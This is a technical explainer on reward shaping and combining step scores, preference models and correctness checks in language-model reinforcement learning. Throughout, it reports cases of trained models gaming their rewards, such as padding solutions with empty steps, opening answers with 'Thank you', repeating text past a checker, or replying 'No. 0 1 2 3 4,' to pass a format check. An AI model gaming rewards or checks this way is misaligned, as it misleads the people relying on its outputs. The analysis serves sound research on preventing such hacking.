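Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, return to ordinary potentials for states. They show pairs of images from a robot's training to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, and ask which image is closer to a stated goal. A preference model learns from these answers to score images. They map each score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and use it as the potential Φ(s), but set the potential to zero at the end of an episode.

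The original theorem then guarantees the same optimal policies however bad the answers are. When the potential changes, the program recalculates the bonuses in its stored experience. Bahrpeyma explains that this preserves the potential form as long as both terms of each bonus use the same version of Φ. The shaped reward therefore changes during training, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner handles those changes.

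Müller and Kudenko tested seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer and switching on a light. The vision-language models were small, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. One of the two models chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Even so, learning was faster on average than with the task reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where accuracy was at chance.

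In the most direct comparison, Müller and Kudenko added the preference model's score to the task reward without converting it into a potential-based bonus. This worked about as well as the bonus on two tasks but interfered with learning a good policy on three others. In another test, they replaced the vision-language model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. Agents that had to open a door were slower at first than agents without a bonus, but still learned the task and eventually did better. The researchers suggest that even a misleading potential may have made the agents explore more.

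### Why advice cannot be both reward and mere guidance

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a bonus whose expected value matched the advice at every step and that left the task's optimal policy unchanged. No bonus can do both for all advice, whatever the starting potential. A policy's expected return depends only on expected rewards, so a bonus that matches H on average ranks policies exactly as R + H does. With the bad adviser in the two-by-two grid, walking back and forth forever then has a higher expected return than reaching the goal.

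The corrected 2020 method gives the agent a bonus that matches the advice, but the agent then subtracts the value of that advice every time it chooses an action. PBIM gives a bonus and later subtracts it, while ADOPS adjusts the bonus wherever it would change the best action.

A potential learned from pictures avoids the conflict because it never uses the advice as a reward. This also limits what a person can ask for. Suppose someone wants a robot arm to take a slightly slower route to a drawer to stay away from a glass. A low potential near the glass would subtract reward when the arm approached and add it back when the arm left, so the faster route would remain optimal. If the person wants the arm to avoid the glass even after training, the designer has to add that wish to the task reward and accept a different optimal policy.

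## Scores for each step of a mathematical solution

A long mathematical solution resembles the maze. A language model may write twenty steps before it reaches the final answer, and a program that checks only that answer can't show which step went wrong. Developers therefore train a *process reward model*, which scores every step. In the original version of this method, people judge the steps of sample solutions and the model learns to predict their judgements.

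Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked people to mark the first serious mistake in solutions to grade-school problems, which gave them labels for 9,856 steps. In training, a language model generated 96 candidates for each step, the program kept the one with the highest score, and the language model learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Each step was a separate episode, so the program never added scores across steps.

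Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels on harder problems but used the scores only to choose among finished solutions. They multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step was correct. Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise this product, because no score exceeds 1. Four steps that score 0.98 each give 0.92, and eight give 0.85. They solved 78.2% of their test problems by picking the highest-scoring solution to each from those generated by a model based on GPT-4.

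Since then, developers have largely replaced the human labels with automatic ones. A language model completes an unfinished solution several times, and the label is how often, or whether, it reaches the right answer. Developers also began using step scores as rewards during training, where the standard algorithms add them up.

### Adding scores or adding changes

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and each step's score estimates the chance that the solution so far will lead to a right answer. Before the first step, this estimate is 0.5. One solution takes four steps, which score 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Another has the same four steps but adds an empty step after each, such as "Let us continue", which leaves the score unchanged. A third restates the problem eight times and stops without an answer. Each of its steps scores 0.6, because a good solution could still follow.

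| Solution | Final-answer reward | With scores added | With changes in score added | With changes added and the last score set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, right answer | 1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Eight steps, right answer | 1 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Eight steps, no answer | 0 | 4.8 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

When the program adds the scores, restating the problem eight times earns a higher total than solving it in four steps. Each further restatement adds 0.6, much as each lap of a positive cycle earned the dog more praise.

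When each step earns the change in score since the previous step, an empty step earns nothing. Over a whole solution, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the starting score. The starting score is the same for every solution to the problem, so it can't affect which solution is best, but the last score can. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, the starting score is 0.5, and the changes count double (β = 2). An unusual but correct solution that ends at 0.2 earns 1 + 2(0.2 − 0.5) = 0.4, while a persuasive wrong one that ends at 0.9 earns 0 + 2(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8.

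The cancellation is harmless if the program uses the same last score for every solution, right or wrong. The usual choice is zero, as at the end of any episode. The final step then subtracts the score the solution had built up, so the totals differ only by the final-answer reward. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this condition for language models that act over several turns. A last score equal to the final-answer reward would also be harmless, since it would only multiply that reward by a constant.

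### Training with and without the fix

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested summed step scores on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. A right answer earned 5 points and each step earned its score from a process reward model, so six steps at 0.9 earned more than a right answer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote a long list of steps such as "Solve", "Step ready" and "Step nothing", for a total return of 146. "Step ready" scored only 0.12, but adding any step with a positive score increases the total.

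They tried two remedies:

- *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and reduces any positive result to zero. Good steps then earn nothing and doubtful ones cost something. With a threshold of 0.7, the four-step solution above loses 0.1 and its padded version loses 0.2.
- *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, and gives the final step only the final-answer reward.

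The table gives accuracy on MATH, a test of competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely next word.

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Final answer | 30.6% |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer and both remedies | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the end of the first pass through the training questions, because accuracy fell after that. The remedies prevented the collapse but improved little on the final-answer reward alone. On three models with about 7 billion parameters, using both remedies changed accuracy by +0.4, −0.4 and +0.2 points. The gains were 1 to 2 points when the models chose words at random in proportion to their probabilities.

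Neither remedy is potential-based shaping. With Clip, a model can avoid a penalty by stopping before a doubtful but necessary step. Delta subtracts in the opposite order from the shaping formula, so the return from any step onwards is that step's own score plus the final-answer reward. Approval of later steps therefore doesn't affect which step is best, as with the maze robots at γ = 0, but the final-answer reward and the step's own score do. If a right answer earns 5 points, a step that scores 1 can beat one that scores 0 even if it makes the model almost 20 percentage points less likely to finish correctly.

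Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, rewarded each step for how much it changed the chance of success. They estimated that chance by having another language model, the *prover*, finish the solution. When they rewarded the chance itself and used a strong prover, the trained model only rephrased the question. Rephrasing scored high because a strong prover could still solve the problem afterwards. Rewarding the change instead gives a rephrasing almost no reward, since it barely affects the chance of success.

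With rewards for change, Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters became over 7% more accurate on MATH than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller one learned about six times as fast. If an algorithm added up the exact changes over a whole solution, the total would be the final-answer reward minus a constant, and the optimal policy would stay the same. Setlur and colleagues' algorithm instead credits each step only with its own change, so it can favour a step that helps the prover over one that would help the model being trained. Their analysis requires that the two models not differ too much in which steps help them.

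### The worst step instead of the sum

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum with the minimum, so a solution's score is that of its worst step. In the example above, the four-step solution and its padded version then both score 0.6.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks before it was trained with a process reward model built from Lightman and colleagues' labels. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed after 25 updates, and accuracy fell to about 30% by update 80. The process reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

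With the minimum, accuracy rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final-answer checks alone. Combining the minimum with checks on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%, but almost all of the additional gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, each of the three methods averaged between 45% and 46%. The benefit in speed is clearer, since the model needed only about 30% as many updates with step scores to match the accuracy it reached with checks alone.

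Averaging step scores works less well than taking the minimum, because a model can raise the average by adding easy steps. Adding four steps that score 0.95 to the four-step solution raises its average from 0.75 to 0.85. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a model doing this in training. A reward weighted 40% on average step correctness and 60% on a verdict on the solution did worst of the methods tested, because the model split simple operations into many small steps. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward of +1 for each sentence that agreed with the source text and −1 for any other. The model produced correct sentences that added no information, so the researchers added a penalty for repeating earlier sentences.

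### When the scores themselves are wrong

A process reward model can correctly judge that "Let us continue" contains no mistake. The problem is then that the same correct judgement is rewarded repeatedly. Rewarding the difference between consecutive scores fixes this, but it can't fix a score that is wrong to begin with.

Cheng and colleagues' method of using the minimum step score also failed when they trained on step scores alone. After about 270 updates, the language model began to answer mathematical problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these openings high scores without taking into account that no solution followed. Training failed in this kind of way in every run without final-answer checks, but checks on a tenth of the problems kept it stable.

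Rewarding the change in score at each step wouldn't have helped. If the problem starts at 0.5 and "Thank you" scores 0.95, the change is 0.45, more than the four-step solution's total of 0.4. Setting the last score to zero would remove this advantage, but without a reward for the final answer, every response would earn the same total and training wouldn't favor solving the problem.

By Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem, even absurd scores leave the optimal policy unchanged when the reward is for the final answer and the last score is zero. Bad scores can still mislead the learner for a long time, as the overrated dead end did.

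The final-answer check can fail too. *VeriGate* (2026) describes such checks as hard to exploit as long as the checker is trustworthy. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, which gave the step scores double weight, the checker began to accept long, highly repetitive solutions as correct. Within five updates, the model had learned to repeat itself and its accuracy collapsed.

Developers who don't fully trust the step scores can also fade them out during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a language model to edit videos with tools. With a fixed weight on step scores, the step reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. Fading the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. With fading, the final score on three kinds of task was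 0.568, compared with 0.559 for training on outcomes alone. On a fourth kind, the improvement over the untrained model was 0.141 instead of 0.050.

### Potentials in recent language-model training

Several papers from 2026 borrow the potential-based form for language models. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that its bonus preserves the optimal policies. Its reward model gives one score to the reasoning as a whole, not to each step. The reward model learned from pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer, with another language model judging which was better reasoned. In training, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 and a right one gets 0.8 + 0.2q, where q is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning.

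The derivation starts from differences between successive scores, but the last score remains in the total, so the reward distinguishes between correct solutions that the final-answer reward would treat as equal. A model that could solve every problem would still always answer correctly, since any right answer earns more than any wrong one. A less capable model might give up some accuracy. If one method is right 60% of the time with q = 0.2, and another is right 55% of the time with q = 0.9, they earn 0.504 and 0.539 on average, so the less accurate method has the higher average reward.

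The leftover score probably also makes the bonus useful. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that generates several solutions to each problem and compares their total rewards with the group's average. If the last score were zero, the bonus would lower every total in the group by the same amount, and the comparison would cancel it out.

They compared the bonus with training on the final-answer reward alone. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks.

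| Language model | Final answer only | With the reasoning bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.4% | 24.2% |

Other papers make more cautious claims about the theorem. *TACO* (2026) rewards a language model for the change in the correctness of its provisional answer after it uses a tool. The paper sets the final potential to zero but doesn't claim that this preserves the optimal policy, because GRPO rescales the rewards and the provisional answer only approximates the value of a state. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Its ideal step reward is positive for valid steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards, but the paper treats this only as a design guide because the true state values are unknown. *PGPO*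 (2026) estimates potentials from groups of attempts and uses their differences to assign credit to actions.

### Right answers for bad reasons

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes that language models sometimes guess an answer to a scientific problem and then verify it, without deriving it, partly because they were trained on final-answer checks. If only the final answer counts, guessing is always better than giving up. The paper leaves this conjecture to a future training experiment, but it motivates a proposal to penalise bad reasoning as well as wrong answers.

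Uesato and colleagues had already measured how often correct answers rest on faulty steps. When they trained a language model on final answers without first training it on human-written solutions, at least 12.4% of its correct answers contained a mistake in the reasoning. With human-written solutions and step scores, the figure was 3.8%, although final-answer accuracy changed less. The human-written solutions may explain much of this difference, because a model that started from them, was trained on final answers and used a learned score to select its solutions reached 3.7%. The raters disagreed a good deal about what counted as a mistake.

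Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models to recognise good solutions. Labels from their large process reward model worked noticeably better than labels from a final-answer check, even when both labelled only whole solutions. They attribute this to the final-answer check marking solutions as good when they reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

Potential-based step rewards can't make a model favor a sound derivation over a guess once it has finished learning, because when the last score is set to zero, both have equal totals if they reach the same right answer. To favor the derivation, a developer has to include the quality of the reasoning, q, in the total, as Zhang and colleagues' formula does. A correct guess with q = 0.1 then earns 0.82, and a correct derivation with q = 0.9 earns 0.98.

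## Preference models added to checks of correct answers

Zhang and colleagues' formula adds a score for the reasoning to a check of the final answer. Developers can also add a preference model's score for the whole answer, which reflects tone, clarity and helpfulness as well as content. The combined reward is again R + βH, where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and H is the preference model's score.

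### A whole answer is a single action

A potential can't express a liking for one finished answer over another. If the complete answer counts as one action, the episode has only two states, the prompt and the end. The end has a potential of zero, so the shaping term is

γ × 0 − Φ(prompt) = −Φ(prompt)

Every answer to the prompt receives the same amount, −Φ(prompt). A designer could use it to reward answers to hard questions more than answers to easy ones, but not to reward a polite answer more than a curt one to the same question. The total is the same if each word counts as a separate action, because the terms in between cancel.

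A score that differs between two answers to the same prompt is not potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem implies that adding such a score will change which answer is best for some task reward.

A small weight β limits the harm. If H lies between 0 and 1 and β is below 1, every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one. Approval then only breaks ties among correct answers, which is usually why developers add it.

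As with Zhang and colleagues' bonus, a model that can't solve every problem may still lose some accuracy in exchange for approval. Suppose such a model can answer in two styles. Style X is a terse calculation that is correct 60% of the time and has an approval score of 0.2. Style Y is a friendly explanation that is correct 50% of the time and has an approval score of 0.9, whether or not the answer is right. Under R + βH, X scores 0.6 + 0.2β and Y scores 0.5 + 0.9β, so Y scores higher once β exceeds 1/7. At β = 0.2, for example, Y scores 0.68 and X scores 0.64.

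### How the drift penalty turns scores into odds

The threshold of 1/7 applies to a model that is free to choose the better style every time. In practice, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, as in the objective that Wang and colleagues give in their survey of reward hacking. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) for the probability under the new policy. Training then maximises

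average reward − τ × average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The second average runs over the new policy's answers and measures its drift, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The number τ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The optimum is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes τ log Z minus τ times the KL divergence of π from π\*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π\* is the best policy.

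Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z. Adding βH to the reward multiplies the odds between answers y₁ and y₂ by

exp(β(H(y₁) − H(y₂))/τ)

This factor equals 1 only if the preference model gives both answers the same score, so any positive β, however small, changes the optimal policy. A bonus of −Φ(prompt) does not change it, because the bonus cancels when comparing any two answers to the same prompt.

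The formula also applies to the choice between styles if R is each style's average reward. Suppose the starting model uses both styles equally often and τ = 0.1.

| Approval weight β | Share of answers in style Y | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 57.3% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 55.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |

At β = 0.1, X still has the higher combined score, but Y's share has already risen from 27% to 43%.

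### Other ways to combine the two signals

A developer can give credit for approval only when the answer is correct, as Zhang and colleagues did with their reasoning score. X then scores 0.6 × (1 + 0.2β) and Y scores 0.5 × (1 + 0.9β). At β = 0.2, X scores higher, with 0.624 to Y's 0.59. At β = 1, Y scores higher, with 0.95 to X's 0.72. Under this rule a wrong answer gets no reward, however well liked it is, but a well-liked style can still make up for lower accuracy. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar rule for open-ended questions, where preference models supply most of the reward. If a program finds an invented reference or link in an answer, the reward drops to zero.

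A stricter idea is to let approval rank answers only against others with the same result. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, generate several answers to each question and rank the correct ones above the wrong ones, with a learned score deciding the order within each group. They then turn the ranks into evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. (In this kind of training, an answer's "advantage" is its standing relative to the other answers in its group, not relative to the best action.)

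Here this rule favours Y, even though X is more accurate. If one answer is drawn at random from each style, the X answer ranks higher only when it is correct and the Y answer is wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the time. The Y answer ranks higher in the other 70% of cases, either because it alone is correct or because both answers have the same result and approval favours Y. In groups that draw equally on both styles, Y has an average advantage of +0.4 and X has −0.4. Training can therefore favour the policy with fewer correct answers, even though the ranking always puts a correct answer above a wrong one in the same group.

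The spacing between scores matters because a difference of one place in the ranking counts the same whether it separates a correct answer from a wrong one or a liked answer from a disliked one. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using narrow bands. Its method, HERO, rescales the preference scores of wrong answers to between −0.05 and 0.05 and those of correct answers to between 0.95 and 1.05. When a group contains both styles among its correct answers and among its wrong ones, X averages 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 and Y averages 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The two styles tie because the width of each band, 0.1, equals the difference in their accuracy. With bands twice as wide, which the paper uses for answers that are harder to check, Y averages 0.6 and X averages 0.5.

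The developer can set the trade-off directly with a constraint, choosing the policy with the highest approval among those that are correct at least 60% of the time. This minimum rules out any use of Y. If the minimum is 55%, the best policy uses each style half the time.

| Rule | X | Y | Favoured style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 0.60 | 0.50 | X |
| Sum, β = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.68 | Y |
| Approval for correct answers only, β = 0.2 | 0.624 | 0.59 | X |
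| Approval for correct answers only, β = 1 | 0.72 | 0.95 | Y |
| Evenly spaced ranks, correct answers first | −0.4 | +0.4 | Y |
| Narrow bands of ±0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | tie |
| Highest approval with at least 60% correct | 0.20 | ruled out | X |

The last option is to train on the check first and add approval late. Suppose each update changes the log odds between the styles in proportion to the difference in their scores. After 1,300 updates on the check alone, where X leads by 0.1, the model strongly favours X. Adding approval with β = 0.2 gives Y a lead of 0.04, so reversing the preference would take another 3,250 updates. If the developer stops after 400, the policy still uses X, even though Y is optimal under the combined score. With β = 1, Y leads by 0.6 and the reversal takes only 217 updates.

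This reverses the order that Knox and Stone used in mountain car, where approval faded early and the task reward set the final objective. When approval comes last, it sets the final objective, and the model stays accurate only because training stops before it fully adapts to that objective.

### When the approval weight cancels

All these calculations assume that β keeps the size the developer gave it. A common form of GRPO, the algorithm that compares a group of answers to the same question, breaks this assumption. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula for an answer's advantage:

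advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose every answer in a group is correct. Each reward is 1 + βH, so subtracting the average leaves β(H − average H). The standard deviation is β times the standard deviation of H. Dividing one by the other removes β:

advantage = (H − average H) / (standard deviation of H)

If four correct answers have approvals of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, whether β is 1 or 0.001. Two correct and two wrong answers would get advantages of the same size from the check alone. β also cancels out when every answer is wrong. Without approval, GRPO would learn nothing from a group of all correct or all wrong answers, because the rewards would be equal.

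Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this effect for a bonus based on how a model's uncertainty varies as it writes. They limited the bonus to 0.05 in either direction, while answers earned +1 for agreeing with the majority and −1 for disagreeing, so the bonus could never reverse that order. In unanimous groups, however, the bonus was the only source of differences, and its weight almost entirely cancelled. (The cancellation is only approximate because software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

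*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves the corresponding result for groups of agents that all fail at a task. The study's software pooled about 50 steps from each of four attempts before normalising, and a tiny signal produced advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The effect disappears only if the signal is small compared with other variation in the group or with the added constant.

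When a group contains two answers, one in each style, one always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1. For any β from just above 0 to about 1.4, the Y answer gets the +1 in 70% of groups, as it does under the ranking rule. Training therefore favours Y even at β = 0.001, where the sum is higher for X (0.6002 against 0.5009).

Larger groups are less often unanimous, but on easy questions most groups can still be entirely correct. If style X is correct 99% of the time and style Y 97%, a group with four answers in each style is entirely correct 85% of the time. In those groups, approval alone determines the update. Together, they push the model towards Y far more than the few groups with a mistake push it towards X. As a model gets better at its training questions, more of its updates come from approval, even if the developer leaves β unchanged.

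*GDEPO* (2026) proves that, for combined rewards in general, a correct answer can also have a negative advantage. Suppose β = 1 and a group has three correct answers with approvals of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and a wrong one with 0.2. The rewards are 1.9, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.2. The third correct answer's reward is below the average of 1.3, so training makes that answer less likely. Under Pronesti and colleagues' ranks, a correct answer ranked fifth out of eight has an advantage of −0.29.

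The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of answers when a preference model supplied the reward, because the division enlarges small, noisy score differences. Removing the division made little difference when rewards were sparse and reliable.

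*GDPO* (2026) found a drawback to leaving out the division when a reward for calling software tools correctly was combined with one for using the right format. The model never learned the format without the division, but reached 76% correct formatting with it. The paper's own method, which normalises each reward separately before adding them, reached 81% and raised average tool-calling accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%.

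Normalising correctness and approval separately doesn't keep approval's influence small either. Suppose two correct answers and one wrong answer each have an approval score of 0.50, and a second wrong answer has 0.52. Adding the normalised scores gives each correct answer 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 and the second wrong answer −1 + 1.73 = 0.73, so a difference of 0.02 in approval ranks a wrong answer first.

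### Results with sums, bands and ranks

Early evidence discouraged developers from adding a preference model's score to a reward for correct answers. For *Tulu 3* (2024), researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems with a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared runs with and without the preference model's score at six strengths of the drift penalty, from 0.1 down to 0.001. The correctness reward worked better alone. The preference scores seemed to add noise, especially in the average over other tests.

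The preference model was still useful as a starting point for the training algorithm's running estimate of how much reward to expect from an unfinished answer. Starting the estimate this way gave the highest test scores. Approval then helps learning without entering the reward, much like the adjusted starting values in Wiewiora's equivalence, so the objective stays the same.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a more cautious use of preference rewards, for a model meant for ordinary conversation as well as reasoning. The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the developers included preference rewards only in the last 400 because they had found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on CodeForces programming problems fell.

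The developers also used automatic checks to score mathematics, code and logic, and preference models to score general requests. A reward for answers to one prompt doesn't change the best answer to another. But the same network answers both kinds of prompt, so training it with preference models on general requests can alter how it writes code. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes the same division between checkable and open-ended tasks.

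One reward in DeepSeek-R1's training changed the objective for reasoning, and the developers accepted the change. Early versions mixed English and Chinese in their reasoning, so the developers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward slightly lowered performance, but people found the reasoning easier to read.

HERO provides better evidence for mixing both signals on the same question. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They tested it on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two with awkwardly formatted answers, which another language model graded.

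| Training reward | Easily checked answers | Hard-to-check answers |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Check alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |

Plain weighted sums did no better than the check. With 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight on the check, they scored 57.6%, 58.7% and 55.9% on the easily checked benchmarks. On one of the two harder benchmarks, they scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the check alone and 73.2% for HERO. Some of HERO's lead comes from a separate feature that gives more weight to questions on which the learned scores vary widely. Without this feature, HERO scored 60.8% on the easily checked benchmarks and 69.4% on the harder one, still higher than any of the sums.

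Most of the benefit came from distinguishing among answers that the check had rejected. Scoring rejected answers within a range, while still giving every accepted answer the same reward, raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easier benchmarks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the harder test. This probably helped because many rejected answers were partly or entirely right. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the best checking program never accepted a wrong answer but accepted only 68% of the correct ones.

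HERO's learned score is also an unusual kind of approval because the model that produces it was trained on mathematics solutions with checkable answers. The score therefore mainly predicts correctness, and it is usually higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones. A model trained to predict which answers people enjoy reading might not help in the same way.

Even this score was unsafe to use alone. When Tao and colleagues trained a model only on this score, using hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost to zero by step 150. With easily checked problems, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

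Pronesti and colleagues compared their ranking rule with sums on seven mathematics benchmarks, using scores from a process reward model. Their formula splits a total weight of 1 between the check and the learned score. Because GRPO ignores the reward's overall scale, each split corresponds to a value of β.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Check alone | 37.4% |
| Sum, β = 0.25 | 39.5% |
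| Sum, β = 1 | 37.5% |
| Sum, β = 4 | 36.0% |
| Separate normalisation | 37.6% |
| Correct answers first, then learned score | 42.1% |

They attribute the ranking rule's higher score to the strict priority it gives the check. But by their own calculation, a sum also puts every correct answer above every wrong one when β is below 1 and the learned score lies between 0 and 1. The sum with β = 0.25 meets this condition and still scored 2.6 points lower than the ranking rule, so priority for the check can't explain the difference. The difference might come from the even spacing of the ranks, or from chance, since each figure comes from a single run.

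Pronesti and colleagues also trained for three times as long to see whether the model would exploit the learned score. With a plain sum, the average learned score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, answers grew from 410 to 981 tokens (word fragments), and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. With ranking, the learned score rose from 0.64 to 0.77, answers grew from 395 to 740 tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. Ranking slowed the exploitation and reduced the loss of accuracy, but the longer, higher-scoring answers were still no more accurate.

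### Penalties where no check exists

No program can decide whether an answer is correct in counselling or fiction, so a preference model may have to serve as the main reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model for 200 steps on each of these tasks. The preference model for counselling had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements, and the one for fiction from people's choices between stories. The researchers estimated true quality with external benchmarks.

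When training used only the preference model, the preference score rose throughout, while benchmark performance peaked and then declined. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Opening with "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, which may be why a model that scores replies one at a time doesn't penalize it.

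Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds a changing list of penalties. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for undesirable habits that the preference model seems to reward, and can add one to the list. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the list, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. Dynalize removes a penalty once the sampled answers no longer trigger it.

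| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Fiction, preference model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Fiction, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize lowered the preference model's own scores, as a useful correction should if part of the higher score came from habits like "galactic". The penalties change the optimal policy by design, and they improve the result because the preference model was a flawed statement of the goal. They don't remove the problem, since both benchmark scores still fell somewhat after their peak. Retraining the preference model on the habits that Dynalize had found didn't prevent reward hacking either.

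Baldo and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty of 0.5 keeps its size. If they did, a penalty of 0.5 would produce nearly the same advantages as a penalty of 50 in a group where one answer was penalized and the preference scores were nearly equal.

### When models game the check

Approval can protect the goal when a model games the check, although in the cases so far it has mostly threatened accuracy. The clearest examples come from instructions with conditions that a program can verify, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The program tests whether the answer meets the condition, but not whether it is good.

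In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained a version of the Tülu model on such checks. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, which tests conditions like those in training, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on a new test with unfamiliar conditions. But its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, a model trained this way tends to satisfy the condition at the expense of the recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest balancing the check with a preference model, whose score counts only when the answer passes.

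When the check is the only reward, a useless answer that passes and a good recipe that passes are both optimal, so the model may learn to give whichever is easier. Adding an approval score to answers that pass gives the recipe the higher reward. If the score's weight is small enough, passing the check still adds more reward than approval can.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in much stronger models. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request alone, it gave a full explanation, which language-model judges rated 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checking program gave this reply full credit, but the judges rated it 2.00.

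Yoon and colleagues then trained five smaller models. Their correction, CALIF, measures how probable the answer would be if the starting model were given the request without the extra condition, and it doesn't use a preference model. An answer like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would be very improbable. Rewarding probability alone also fails, because models learn to repeat predictable phrases. CALIF therefore takes two of the starting model's answers, one written with the condition and one without, and uses their probabilities as lower and upper limits. An answer between the limits that meets at least one condition earns an extra 0.1. An answer above the upper limit earns nothing, even if it passes.

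| Training | Conditions met | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Check alone | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF met fewer conditions than training on the check alone did, so a developer who looked only at the check would choose the worse method. On prompts where the starting model failed the check and the trained model passed it, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points with the check alone and 0.28 points with CALIF.

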